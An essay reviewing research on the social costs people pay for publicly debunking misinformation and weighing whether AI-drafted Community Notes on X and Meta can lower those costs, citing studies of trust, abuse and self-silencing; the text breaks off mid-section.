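# The social costs of debunking and what they mean for AI-assisted community fact-checking

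## How false posts get corrected, and the case for letting AI help

Debunking means saying publicly that a claim is false or misleading and explaining why. Friends do it in replies and group chats, journalists do it professionally, and on several large platforms volunteers write short notes that appear beneath misleading posts. Since 2025, AI systems have written such notes too. A person who debunks may lose a friend, lose standing in a group or face repeated abuse, and some people who notice a false claim may say nothing for that reason. Crowd-written notes and AI both allow a post to be corrected without any one person being visibly responsible for the correction.

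### One false post, four corrections

In 2026, during the count for the Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while the agency was updating California's ballot totals. People shared the changing numbers as evidence that somebody was rigging the count against one of the candidates, Spencer Pratt, and Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), helped spread the claim. According to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by the election researcher Renée DiResta (2026), California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote it up. Volunteers and AI systems submitted notes to go under the posts, but none ever appeared.

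Suppose first that a friend of someone who shared the screenshot had replied that the numbers changed because the agency was still updating them. This is a social correction, in which one ordinary user corrects another, usually in a reply or a group chat. The friend's name or handle is on the reply, everyone in the thread can respond, and anyone can read the friend's other posts to learn their politics. The friend is publicly responsible for the correction and alone bears the consequences if the exchange goes badly.

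In a professional fact-check, a journalist or fact-checking organisation publishes a verdict on a claim, and the organisation is accountable for it. PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership* describes how this worked on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which Meta owns. Fact-checkers chose claims by their organisation's editorial standards, did original reporting from primary sources, interviews and data, and then rated the claim. When they found a post false or misleading, Meta reduced its distribution and notified people who had shared it. An angry reader could therefore blame the fact-checkers for the verdict and Meta for acting on it.

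A community note is a short text with a source, written by a volunteer, that a platform attaches to a post once enough raters of differing views find it helpful. On X, notes don't name their author. Each appears under the line "Readers added context they thought people might want to know", which presents it as coming from readers in general. X says that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. Making this believable took the team that built the feature a lot of work. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recalled that in 2021 people who saw a box on a tweet assumed that Twitter had written it or that its chief executive had put it there. The first design was an orange box headed "This is misleading information". The team rewrote that line many times, and its members still avoid the phrase "fact check" when discussing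 the product.

An AI-drafted note enters the same pool as the volunteers' notes and faces the same raters, but it is harder to say who is responsible for it. X labels the text as AI-generated on the rating form and on the note's detail page (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Each AI note writer (an automated account that submits notes through X's public interface) also has an operator, whose X account must have a verified email address and phone number. DiResta runs one of these bots and approves every draft before raters see it. X itself runs the six that dominate the programme. A reader could reasonably attribute a note to the machine, its operator, or the raters who let it through.

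### The life of a community note

Most of what follows describes X, whose programme is the oldest; Meta's differs in a few details.

A note often starts with a request. Any user who doubts a post can request a note from the post's menu. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that if there are enough requests, "Community Notes contributors will see an alert". These contributors, volunteers whom X has admitted to the programme, can also write notes on any post without a request. X now also sorts requested posts into lists from which AI note writers choose what to write about. It adds to these lists posts under which people have asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, whether the claim is true.

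The next step is drafting the note. On X, a note submitted through the developer interface must be 1 to 280 characters long, link to a source, and classify the post as misleading or not misleading. Human contributors have to earn the ability to write notes, and they lose it if others keep finding their notes unhelpful. AI note writers qualify separately, by submitting trial notes to automated checks. Meta's platforms allow up to 500 characters and also require a source.

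Other contributors, called raters, then mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can add tags to explain their ratings, such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". X uses bridging-based ranking, which favors notes approved by people who usually disagree with one another, rather than simply adding up the votes. It infers who usually disagrees from their earlier ratings.

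From the ratings an algorithm gives the note one of three statuses:

- Currently Rated Helpful means that raters who normally disagree have agreed that the note helps.
- Currently Rated Not Helpful means that the note had enough ratings for a judgement and the judgement went against it.
- Needs More Ratings covers everything else, and most notes stay there.

The last label is a little misleading. As the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) explains, some of these notes have had too few raters, in practice fewer than about ten. Others have had dozens of raters and many favourable ratings, but nearly all of those came from one political side. The system holds such notes back in case raters from the other side later rate them favourably too.

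Only notes with the first status are displayed. X shows them to everyone under the post and notifies people who had already engaged with it. A note about a picture or video can also appear on matching copies elsewhere on X. Both X and Meta leave the post up, and notes on Meta's platforms do not reduce a post's reach as professional fact-checks did. Baxter and colleagues at X said in 2024 that they had no way to promote or demote a particular note, had never changed the status of one, and would sooner switch off the whole system than do so.

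A note's status can still change after the note is displayed, and people have learned how to change it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a post in which an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed a note the same day, and about three hours later it was rated Currently Rated Helpful. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. After roughly a day, the note had fallen back to Needs More Ratings, though the contributor's name was never at risk.

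### From Birdwatch to Collaborative Notes

Keith Coleman, who leads the programme at X, dates the idea to the end of 2019. At the time, Twitter and its competitors relied on their own staff or on professional media partners to decide what was misleading. Coleman complained that these decisions often took days and covered few posts, and that many people did not want a technology or media company making them. He argued that people are unlikely to learn much from a label they think is biased.

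The pilot opened in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation*, Twitter promised notes in the community's voice, which would at first appear only on a separate site. Five hundred people took part on the first day. Bridging was not yet in use, and a note counted as helpful when 84 per cent of its raters said it was.

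Contributors' names also appeared on their notes at first, because the designers thought readers would trust a note more if they could see who had written it. But contributors were uncomfortable, the designer Lucas Neumann recalled, with having their names attached to a tweet from the president or someone else with a large following. Academic research also suggested that people share opinions more freely when peers cannot identify them, and in November 2021 Twitter began giving contributors aliases. Coleman came to prefer aliases because he thought a note should persuade by its text and sources, whoever wrote it.

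Notes moved onto tweets in stages. As Twitter announced in *Building a better Birdwatch*, a small random group of American users began seeing notes on tweets in March 2022. The rest of the country followed that autumn. Musk bought the company in October, and Birdwatch became Community Notes in November. Social Media Today (2022) reported that by 11 December users everywhere could see and rate notes, though only people in the United States could write them. Contributors in other countries joined over the next two years.

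In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would give up professional fact-checking in the United States. The program ended there on April 7 (KTVU, *Meta to stop fact-checking in the US on April 7*). Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said there would then be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers" (Engadget, *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*). Volunteers' notes, ranked at first by X's algorithm, replaced the professional fact checks. As of September 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* page lists tests in sixteen Latin American countries. Professional fact-checking continues there, as it does elsewhere outside the United States, until Meta is satisfied that the notes work. According to the same page, Meta keeps the notes unsigned because it wants contributors to feel comfortable writing and raters to judge each note on its content.

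X opened note writing to automation in July 2025, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, and it admitted the first AI writer on 2 September. On 5 February 2026 it added Collaborative Notes, which combine human and AI writing. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), a contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. The system then decides whether a revised version is a meaningful improvement. At first, only contributors with "top writer" status, which they earn by writing notes that others find helpful, could start the process.

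### The argument in five premises

Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people and language models should both write notes, but only people should rate them. They argued mainly that models would increase the supply of notes by responding faster and covering the many minor false claims that no volunteer gets to. They expected trust in the notes to survive because it depends on who evaluates them, not on who drafts them. They also warned of dangers, including polished but wrong notes that persuade raters, and more notes than volunteers can rate.

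Another argument for letting AI help starts from the people who make corrections, and it uses four terms. A corrector, or debunker, is anyone who publicly says that a claim is false or misleading. The social cost is the trust, liking, relationships, standing in a group, or freedom from abuse that correctors lose. The expected cost is the social cost a person predicts before correcting, which may be higher or lower than the actual cost. A partisan reading is an observer's inference that someone made a correction to help a political side rather than because the claim was false.

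1. Correctors pay a social cost or fear one, and this suppresses corrections.
2. Part of that cost comes from being taken for a partisan.
3. Unsigned notes, shown only when opposing raters agree, remove both the author's exposure and the partisan reading.
4. AI can write or deliver corrections without a person bearing the cost and without being seen as partisan.
5. Nothing that made community correction work is lost in the process.

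If all five premises hold, AI-assisted notes reduce the social harm that debunkers now suffer, with no loss to the public. If premise 1 is false, AI writers might still be worth having for their speed, but they would not solve a social problem. Premise 3 could be true and premise 4 false, since readers who accept unsigned notes from strangers may be warier of a machine that belongs to X, whose owner had helped to spread the Los Angeles rumour. That case also raises a doubt about premise 3, because nobody could take the notes for partisan acts when nobody outside the programme saw them, and the false posts stood uncorrected on X. Enthusiasm for AI makes premise 5 the easiest to overlook, although Li and colleagues themselves feared that volunteers might lose their motivation once models wrote most of the notes.

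The sections that follow test the premises in turn, beginning with what correctors have actually lost.

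## What people lose by debunking

Premise 1 claims that other people penalise correctors, and that correctors keep quiet because they expect a penalty. The first claim holds for professional fact-checkers, who lose some trust when they debunk something and receive a lot of abuse. The evidence for ordinary users is much thinner, and some of it suggests that people who correct others politely often face little or no penalty.

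The friend who replied to the Los Angeles screenshot could be penalized in four ways. People who read the reply may trust the friend less because they doubt the friend's honesty or motives. The person who shared the screenshot may like the friend less or end the friendship. Someone in the thread may retaliate with insults or threats. And if the friend's own political side wants to believe that somebody rigged the count, it may treat the reply as disloyal. Each of these losses can occur without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

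### Trust

Stein and Meyersohn (2024), in *Whose Pants Are on Fire?*, ran the clearest test of whether people are trusted less when they contradict a claim. They studied readers' trust in journalists who made corrections.

In the first experiment, 691 participants read eight political or economic claims, on topics such as homelessness and the share of overdose deaths that involve fentanyl, and rated how likely each was to be true on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then gave each participant, at random, a fact-check that either confirmed or corrected one claim. The fact-checks were real articles from Check Your Fact, a site with a non-confrontational style according to Dolan (2024), in *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*. One corrected the claim that congressional salaries had risen by 231 per cent in thirty years. Participants then rated how much they distrusted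 the journalist, how surprising they found the verdict, how much evidence they would need to believe it, and how exploitative the article seemed, meaning roughly whether the journalist was using the claim to push an agenda or get attention.

Most participants trusted the journalist whichever kind of article they read. But about 22 per cent of those who read a correction strongly distrusted the journalist, compared with about 10 per cent of those who read a confirmation, according to *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (Nieman Lab, 2024). Participants thought journalists who corrected a claim were more likely to be lying and to have ulterior motives. They also found corrections more surprising and exploitative, and wanted more evidence for them.

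In the second experiment, the claims were not political and the reports were not presented as fact-checks. Another 691 participants read a marketing claim, such as a brand's promise that its cooking hacks would save time, and then a real news report that either confirmed the claim or showed it to be false. Participants again distrusted journalists more when they corrected a claim than when they confirmed it. Avoiding the phrase "fact check", as Community Notes' designers do, therefore solves at most part of the problem.

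Ordinary stubbornness does not easily explain this distrust. It appeared even among participants who already suspected that the claim was false, so a reader could agree with the journalist and still question the journalist's motives. It also persisted among participants who changed their minds about the claim after reading the correction. Conservatives were more distrustful overall, but liberals and conservatives both distrusted corrections more than confirmations.

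Stein and Meyersohn attribute this to the negativity of corrections. People learn to expect others to be agreeable in conversation, and a correction breaks that expectation. Negative statements are also rarer than positive ones, which makes them more surprising. They argue that readers therefore hold a correction to a higher standard and look harder at the corrector's motives, whatever the topic. The cooking hacks fit this explanation well, since few readers could have had a political reason to defend them. Some of the suspicion of correctors therefore has nothing to do with party, although party adds to it, as a later section discusses.

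Journalists may not win back much trust by explaining how they reached a verdict, because Nieman Lab's article reports that trust depended largely on what the verdict was. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* suggests making the correction sound positive. Someone debunking an alternative therapy could begin with the money that its believers waste on it, so that the correction comes across as help. The idea is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it. If negativity arouses suspicion, an unsigned note should arouse some too, because it contradicts the post as flatly as a signed reply does, though no named person would suffer for it.

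These results may not fully carry over to premise 1, because the experiments compared a journalist who debunks with one who confirms. Someone who notices a false claim in a feed usually chooses between debunking it and saying nothing, and neither experiment included a journalist who said nothing. The debunker may have lost trust they already had, or may only have missed the extra trust that comes from agreeing with people.

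Using real articles also meant that the confirmed and corrected claims had to be different, since a claim is either true or false. Some of the gap may therefore come from their subject matter, but the gap appeared with two quite different sets of claims, which is somewhat reassuring.

The evidence is also limited by who was correcting whom. The correctors were journalists, who were strangers to the readers and belonged to a profession that many Americans already distrust. A friend's history with the person being corrected might soften the suspicion, or it might make the contradiction feel like a betrayal. The readers also had no stake in the claims, and nobody had contradicted them personally or embarrassed them before an audience. Finally, the readers found the claims plausible to begin with, and Stein expects that people don't object to seeing a claim debunked if they already strongly disbelieve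 it.

In at least one study of health corrections, however, refuting misinformation on social media did not appear to hurt a source's reputation. The Institute for Public Relations' *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media*, which summarises the study, recommends that more experts try it. By expert sources it means bodies such as well-respected government organisations. The public may already have trusted these bodies enough to accept a disagreement, and we can't assume the same of a friend or a local reporter.

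### Liking and ties

Researchers have often studied whether onlookers believe a false claim less after seeing someone corrected. But there seems to be no published experiment in which people rate an ordinary user's likeability or trustworthiness after that user corrects someone, and this is the experiment most needed to test premise 1. It would be easy to run. Researchers could show people a thread in which an ordinary user shares a false story, vary whether a second ordinary user corrects it, and ask how much readers like and trust the second user. The next section covers what people say they would do to a corrector, which is a different kind of evidence, along with what correctors expect.

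The closest evidence comes from correctors' own reports. Heiss, Nanz and colleagues (2023), in *Peer correction of misinformation on social media*, surveyed 1,513 people about correcting others online, 686 of whom completed all three waves. Participants reported about as many successful corrections as unsuccessful ones. Those who more often corrected people civilly were more likely to report success, and those who reported success also reported that the relationship had benefited. Uncivil correction was associated with damage to the relationship. People were more likely to report success when they corrected someone close to them than when they corrected an acquaintance.

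Correctors report that a correction can help a friendship. This challenges a strong version of premise 1, in which the corrector always loses, but the evidence has limits. It comes only from the correctors, and when they believe a conversation went well, their friends may remember it differently and not have said so. The causation could also be reversed, since a good friendship makes a correction more likely to succeed. More than half of the original participants had also dropped out by the end.

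Selection probably matters most, because people presumably choose to correct friends who will take it well. A survey of corrections that took place therefore misses the friendships that a correction would have ended, because nobody risked one. The survey is better evidence about tone. Rude corrections seem to do more harm than the average correction, however much harm that does.

### Retaliation and abuse

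Professional fact-checkers commonly face abuse. The International Fact-Checking Network, an association based at the Poynter Institute, surveys its members each year about the previous year. About 72 per cent of responding organisations reported harassment or threats for 2023, and 78 per cent for 2024. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, which covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, the figure was 65 per cent of the 137 that answered the question.

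Of the 91 organisations that gave details, 80 per cent said the abuse had targeted particular members of staff and 79 per cent said it had targeted the organisation itself. Facebook was the most common channel, followed by email and X. About 17 per cent had changed the way they work as a result, for example by altering bylines, pausing coverage or adding security measures. Some professionals have therefore chosen to change their bylines, much as Community Notes hides the names of all its contributors, even though their names are part of their credibility. A fifth of all the organisations also faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16 per cent a year earlier.

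The fall from 78 to 65 per cent may mean that people have become less hostile, but it may also reflect the fact that fact-checkers covered fewer subjects in 2025. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75 to 56 per cent, and the shares that covered elections and public health fell by eight or nine points each. An organisation that avoids contentious subjects will probably receive fewer threats even if its critics are just as angry. Almost a quarter of the organisations also said that harassment had become more frequent.

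These surveys cannot show what happens to ordinary users. They count organisations, so one that received a single abusive email all year counts the same as one whose staff faced a daily campaign. They give no risk per correction, so their figures for organisations that publish verdicts all year cannot be applied to a volunteer who may post one reply a month. They have no comparison group of reporters who do other work, many of whom also receive abuse. Fact-checkers are unusually easy to find and blame, because their names are on their articles and, where Meta's fact-checking programme still runs, their verdicts reduce a post's reach. An ordinary user who replies to a cousin does not have that power, but also has no lawyer or colleagues to help. Among the organisations surveyed, 60 per cent offered staff mental health support and 58 per cent offered legal help, though nearly half had no formal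 harassment policy.

The replies ordinary users receive are a better guide to what they lose by debunking. In *Corrective or Backfire*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected English-language tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2020 to July 2021 and used language models to identify those making false claims, such as that the vaccine changes people's genes. They found about 255,000 replies that contradicted a false tweet. Only about 35,000 of these, or 14 per cent, received a direct reply.

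When people did answer, they sided with the falsehood slightly more often than with the corrector. Of 55,549 answers, 43 per cent sided with the falsehood, 37 per cent sided with the corrector and the rest took no side. In a sample of 220 answers that He and colleagues examined closely, only about 7 per cent of those siding with the falsehood attacked the corrector personally, and that category includes "You are completely wrong" as well as plain insults. Far more people offered evidence or anecdotes for their own side. If the sample is typical, the 255,000 corrections drew some 1,700 personal attacks or flat contradictions, fewer than one per hundred corrections.

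This is the best available evidence against the idea that correcting strangers usually brings abuse, and it concerns a heated subject. It still understates the harm, because it leaves out private messages, posts mocking the corrector to someone's own followers, replies that had disappeared before the researchers collected the data, and friends who quietly unfollowed the corrector. The average also hides rare, severe cases. If one corrector in a thousand receives hundreds of abusive messages, that may be the case everyone else remembers, and a person deciding whether to speak up may reasonably care more about it than about the typical one.

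Corrections that drew only supportive replies were slightly more polite and less negative in tone than those that drew only opposition, and more of them linked to a credible source or a fact-check. They also got more likes, 8.6 on average against 6.2. As in the survey by Heiss and colleagues, tone seems to matter here, though a calm reply may also be easier to write under a calm post. Even corrections that drew only opposition got some likes from people who did not join the argument, and a study of the replies alone would miss this approval.

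People who are corrected may react in ways other than attacking the corrector. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) tested this in a field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, they picked 2,000 users who had tweeted one of eleven false political stories already debunked by the fact-checking site Snopes. In one story, Donald Trump, as a landlord, evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The researchers built automated accounts that looked like real people, each at least three months old and with at least 1,000 followers. These accounts replied politely that the article might not be true and that Snopes said it was false, with a link.

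Over the next 24 hours, the accuracy of the news sources that corrected users retweeted fell by roughly 1 per cent, the partisan slant of their retweets rose by a little over 1 per cent, and the toxicity of the language in those retweets rose by about 3 per cent. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change. David Rand, one of the researchers, thought the correction had distracted people, because retweeting takes less thought than writing a tweet. He suggested that a public correction may shift a person's attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment.

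Mosleh and colleagues measured what corrected users retweeted to their own followers, not how they treated the account that corrected them. The study therefore doesn't show retaliation, although reports of it often leave that impression. The effects were also small, and the experiment followed users for only a day. The study does show that even a polite correction stings, which gives people a motive to retaliate.

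*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, a later paper on what appears to be the same experiment, measures more directly how people treated the corrector. Twitter's security systems interfered with the replies, and the analysis covers 1,456 users whom a correction reached. Some of the correcting accounts had followed the user and liked three of the user's tweets the day before. When the account shared the user's politics, this slight tie made the user about 7 percentage points more likely to respond to the correction in some way, and about 5 points more likely to push back against it. Agreement rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance, though it remains possible that agreement and pushback grew equally. People may therefore argue more with a corrector they have a tie to, as well as pay more attention, which is some reason to doubt that findings about strangers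 carry over to friends.

Some users could not receive the correction, most often when an account from the other party had followed them first. About 18 per cent of deliveries failed in that group, against 4 to 6 per cent elsewhere, most likely because users had blocked the account. Any such blocks came before the account had corrected anything, so they were not a penalty for correcting.

People do not seem to take correction well even when no identifiable person delivers it. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable fall in users' misleading posts after a crowd-written note corrected them, and accounts that had been more misleading beforehand went on to post more. One explanation in the paper is that these users feel the correction as a threat to their reputation or identity. If that is right, an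 unsigned note still threatens the corrected user but leaves them no particular person to lash out at.

People whose false claims are debunked have some reason to feel threatened. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel et al., 2025) reports three studies in which people read fact-checks of political figures who had spread falsehoods about abortion. The fact-checks made readers' beliefs more accurate and lowered their opinion of the figure, but did not change their views on abortion policy. In the third study, the damage depended on how well readers already knew the figure, and well-known politicians escaped it. This penalty falls on the person who spread the falsehood and is much of the purpose of debunking, so it should be counted separately from the losses of the person who made the correction. The penalty may well lead to those losses, though, because a minor politician who stands to lose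 supporters over a fact-check has more to gain from discrediting its author than a famous one does.

### Breaking with the group

The last kind of loss comes from one's own side. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and Tribulations*, tested whether online groups punish members who do not share the false news that others share. They followed more than 50,000 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. When one member of a pair shared false stories and the other did not, the two interacted less later. People who are drifting apart politically would show the same pattern without any punishment, so they also ran experiments, which also found a social penalty. It was larger for failing to share false news than for failing to share other content.

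The study supports premise 1 only indirectly, because nobody in it corrected anything. The inference is that if groups turn cold towards members who stay silent, they should be colder still towards a member who says aloud that the group's story is false. This assumes that the group sees the correction as disloyal, when some members might be glad of it.

Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth*, give a reason to think that many would be. They cite the study by Lawson and colleagues as one source of the popular idea that partisans earn credit with their own side by sharing helpful stories, whether or not the stories are true. To test this idea, they ran three surveys between January 2021 and April 2022, in which 3,038 participants judged a total of 588 real headlines. Participants rated how accurate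 each headline was, how favourable it was to their party, and how much sharing it would improve their reputation among people in their network.

In all three surveys, participants expected more credit for news they thought accurate. They also expected more credit for news that favoured their party. Accuracy counted at least as much when a headline helped their party as when it didn't, which is evidence against the idea that partisans reward loyalty at the expense of truth. The result also held when the researchers judged accuracy by whether the headline came from a reputable outlet or a fact-checker's list of falsehoods, instead of using participants' own judgements.

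Ghezae and colleagues then checked these expectations against more than 26,000 tweets sharing the same headlines, using likes per retweet as a measure of approval. True headlines got more approval than false ones, and the difference was no smaller for headlines that favoured the user's party. When they measured accuracy by the survey participants' average judgement instead, it made no clear difference by itself.

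The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lawson and colleagues measured what happens to people who don't share their group's false stories, while Ghezae and colleagues measured the credit people get for the stories they do share. A group can prefer true stories to false ones and still drift away from a member who never shares what everyone else is sharing. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* adds that a like-minded audience is a key condition of partisan sharing, so people evidently adjust what they post to whoever is watching. All three studies concern sharing, however, and correcting someone is a different act because it is addressed to a particular person.

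In surveys by Ghezae and colleagues, accuracy and party advantage each brought credit separately. Someone who debunks the other side's false story can therefore get credit for both. Someone who debunks a story that helps their own side can expect credit for accuracy but not for helping their side, and may lose some for hurting it. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect for an actual correction.

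People who debunk probably fare worst among those who share the most false news. Ghezae and colleagues separately analysed the 21 per cent of participants who said they would probably share more than half of the false headlines they saw. These people also expected credit for sharing what they thought was accurate. But whether a headline was actually true made no detectable difference to the credit they expected, while how favourable it was to their party did. A corrector therefore has to convince these people before getting any credit for being right.

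## The penalties people expect and the ones they would impose

Premise 1 also claims that the social cost suppresses corrections. An imagined cost could do this just as effectively as a real one, because people decide whether to speak before they know how anyone will react. Many people who notice a false claim stay silent, and people generally expect a harsher reaction than others say they would give. It is less clear that this overestimate keeps them quiet.

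### How many people stay silent

Gurgun, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2024), in *Why do we not stand up to misinformation?*, surveyed 250 Facebook users in the United Kingdom and found that 58.8 per cent were reluctant to challenge misinformation. Participants recalled a time when an acquaintance, such as a neighbour or former colleague, shared something false, and rated how likely they had been to challenge it where others could see.

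Other surveys have had similar results. According to *Online Silence*, a review of research on why people do not challenge misinformation, almost 80 per cent of British social media users had never told someone who shared false news that it was false. In another British survey, 58 per cent had come across content they thought was false, but only 21 per cent had done anything to correct it. In Singapore, 73 per cent of users dismissed false posts without taking further action.

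The first of those figures may include people who never saw a friend share anything false. Staying silent also doesn't always do harm, because one good reply under a post may be enough for everyone who reads it.

King's *Understanding User Behavior in the Fight Against Social Media Misinformation* describes a survey of more than 1,000 active social media users in the United States, who overwhelmingly thought that others should make more effort against misinformation than they made themselves. The survey counted commenting on a false post or messaging its author as high effort, reporting the post or blocking its author as low effort, and ignoring it as no effort. King calls this gap hypocrisy, but the survey compared what other people should do with what respondents actually do, so the gap may not come only from holding others to a higher standard. Most people would probably also do less than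 they think they themselves should.

### The reasons they give

Fear is only one reason people don't challenge misinformation. Gurgun and colleagues grouped twenty possible barriers and found that social concerns, effort and lack of interest all affected people's willingness to speak up. Some people also doubt that they know enough. In interviews for *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media*, one person expected strangers to reply, "Who are you to tell this?" Others were afraid of bullying or of offending the person who had shared the claim.

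*Online Silence* borrows a distinction from research on why employees keep quiet at work. Some think speaking up will change nothing, some are protecting themselves, and some are protecting a colleague from embarrassment. Aircrew kept quiet for both of the last two reasons, even though silence in a cockpit can be dangerous. Captains feared embarrassing their first officers, and first officers feared that captains would think them troublemakers. An unsigned note would remove the kind of fear first officers had but not the kind captains had, because the person who made the mistake would still be embarrassed.

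The same review cites interviews with 102 people in Britain about COVID vaccines, which found that a norm of avoiding conflict affected how people responded to misinformation. Such a norm would probably be strong in a family WhatsApp group, whose members expect to deal with one another for years. If someone forwards a false story and nobody answers, everyone learns that members do not challenge each other, and the next false story becomes harder to correct.

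Not everyone is silent for the same reason, or silent everywhere. Scott, Cecchinato and Warner (2026), in *From avoider to challenger*, sorted people in Britain into five types:

- Face-to-face challengers, the largest group, correct people they are close to, but prefer to do it in person.
- Digital challengers, a small group, are comfortable correcting people online, usually because they live apart and already talk that way.
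- On-the-fence receivers think people are entitled to their opinions. When they do object, they use humour or other tactics to protect the relationship.
- Conflict-avoidant receivers think it is impolite to challenge someone, and talk around the subject.
- Can't-be-bothered receivers barely know the person who shared the claim, and do not think a correction is worth the effort or the risk of a bad reaction.

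Scott and colleagues built these types from ten interviews and two surveys, of 100 and 61 people, with the smaller group recruited from the larger. The samples are too small to show how common each type is in the population. But the face-to-face challengers show that surveys about public replies can miss corrections. Someone who sees a cousin's false post and raises it over dinner has corrected it, yet would count as silent on Gurgun and colleagues' question.

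King also found that people were more willing to step in when a friend or relative had posted the claim than when an acquaintance or stranger had. Asking only about acquaintances may therefore overstate how often people stay silent with friends and relatives.

### How a group can misjudge itself

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe the others hold a different one. It could keep people silent even when nobody would punish them for speaking.

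Suppose six friends share a group chat and one of them posts the Los Angeles screenshot. The other five all doubt the claim of a rigged count and would be glad to see somebody correct it. But each thinks the other four would find a correction rude, so each waits for someone else to speak, and nobody does. Each knows that their own silence was out of politeness, but takes the others' silence as a sign that the others believe the claim or dislike arguments. This makes all five more confident in their mistaken guess that a correction would seem rude.

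*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* documents a similar mistake. People across eleven countries underestimated how many others believe that humans are causing climate change.

Pluralistic ignorance can explain silence about false claims only if people privately approve of correction, underestimate how much others approve, and stay quiet because of that underestimate. The evidence is strong for private approval, fairly good for the underestimate, and weak for the claim that the underestimate causes the silence.

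In *Value for Correction*, Bode and Vraga (2021) surveyed 1,043 regular social media users in the United States in late March 2020. About 57 per cent said they liked it when people corrected others on social media, 69 per cent said people should respond when they see someone sharing misinformation, and 68 per cent said addressing misinformation was everyone's responsibility. Democrats and Republicans did not differ. In King's survey, too, more than 70 per cent of Americans, whatever their party, thought individuals should counter misinformation shared by people close to them.

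People can approve of correction and still worry about its effects. Roughly half of Bode and Vraga's respondents also thought that responding to misinformation just confuses everyone, or that it encourages trolling. Those who valued correction more were, if anything, slightly more worried. Among those who had seen COVID-19 misinformation in the past week, only 35 per cent had told someone sharing it that it was misinformation.

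### Expected and reported reactions

In *How would I be perceived if I challenge individuals sharing misinformation?*, Gurgun, Noman and colleagues compared the reactions people expect from others with the reactions they report for themselves. They surveyed 250 Facebook users in the United Kingdom and 212 in Arab countries, most of them in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. Participants rated how they would react if someone challenged misinformation they had posted, then how other people would react if the participant challenged them. If people judged one another accurately, the two averages should match.

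| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | UK: own reaction | UK: expected from others | Arab countries: own reaction | Arab countries: expected from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The challenge would cause offence | 3.78 | 4.72 | 3.51 | 4.04 |
| The relationship would deteriorate | 3.58 | 4.26 | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| The two would interact less | 4.11 | 4.52 | 3.30 | 3.68 |
| The person challenged would feel embarrassed or upset | 4.86 | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.44 |
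| Challenging others is acceptable | 4.95 | 4.29 | 4.74 | 4.40 |

In both samples, people expected a challenge to harm a relationship more than they said it would if they were the one challenged. They also thought others found challenging less acceptable than they themselves did. Gurgun and colleagues write that the Arab sample misjudged acceptability more and attribute this to a cultural emphasis on harmony, but the gap in their averages is about twice as large in the United Kingdom sample.

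People seem to exaggerate the social penalty for correcting an acquaintance, but the penalty does exist. British participants' average rating for interacting less with someone who challenged them was 4.11, just above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant would not rule out seeing less of that person. British participants also predicted embarrassment accurately.

### Does the mistake cause the silence?

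Overestimating a penalty suppresses corrections only if the estimate affects what people do. Gurgun, Arden-Close and colleagues (2025), in *User Correction of Misinformation on Social Media*, tested whether it does in what appears to be the same British sample. They gave participants a story about an asteroid that might hit Earth and told them it was false. They chose this story partly to keep politics out of participants' answers.

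The damage people expected to their relationships did not predict whether they would challenge misinformation after controlling for their age and other expectations. Expecting to embarrass the other person and thinking that others found challenges unacceptable both predicted silence. The strongest predictor was whether participants themselves thought it acceptable to challenge others.

These results fit poorly with the idea that a mistaken fear keeps people quiet. British participants were wrong about damage to relationships, but that error had no clear connection with silence. Their expectations of embarrassment were connected with silence, but those expectations were accurate. Only their beliefs about what others find acceptable were both mistaken and connected with silence, and those beliefs may partly reflect their own discomfort with correcting people.

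The result is not decisive. People who expect to embarrass someone probably also expect to damage the relationship, and a survey of 250 people can't easily separate the two. The 2024 paper by Gurgun and colleagues gave more weight to social concerns than to the wish to spare others, so two analyses of apparently the same answers partly disagree. Both analyses rely on people's own accounts of their willingness to speak, and people may not know why they keep quiet.

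### A parallel among partisans

The best experiments on expected and actual penalties concern people who change their minds about politics. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) asked Democrats and Republicans how members of their own party would treat them if they moved away from the party's usual view, then compared the answers with how party members said they would treat such a person.

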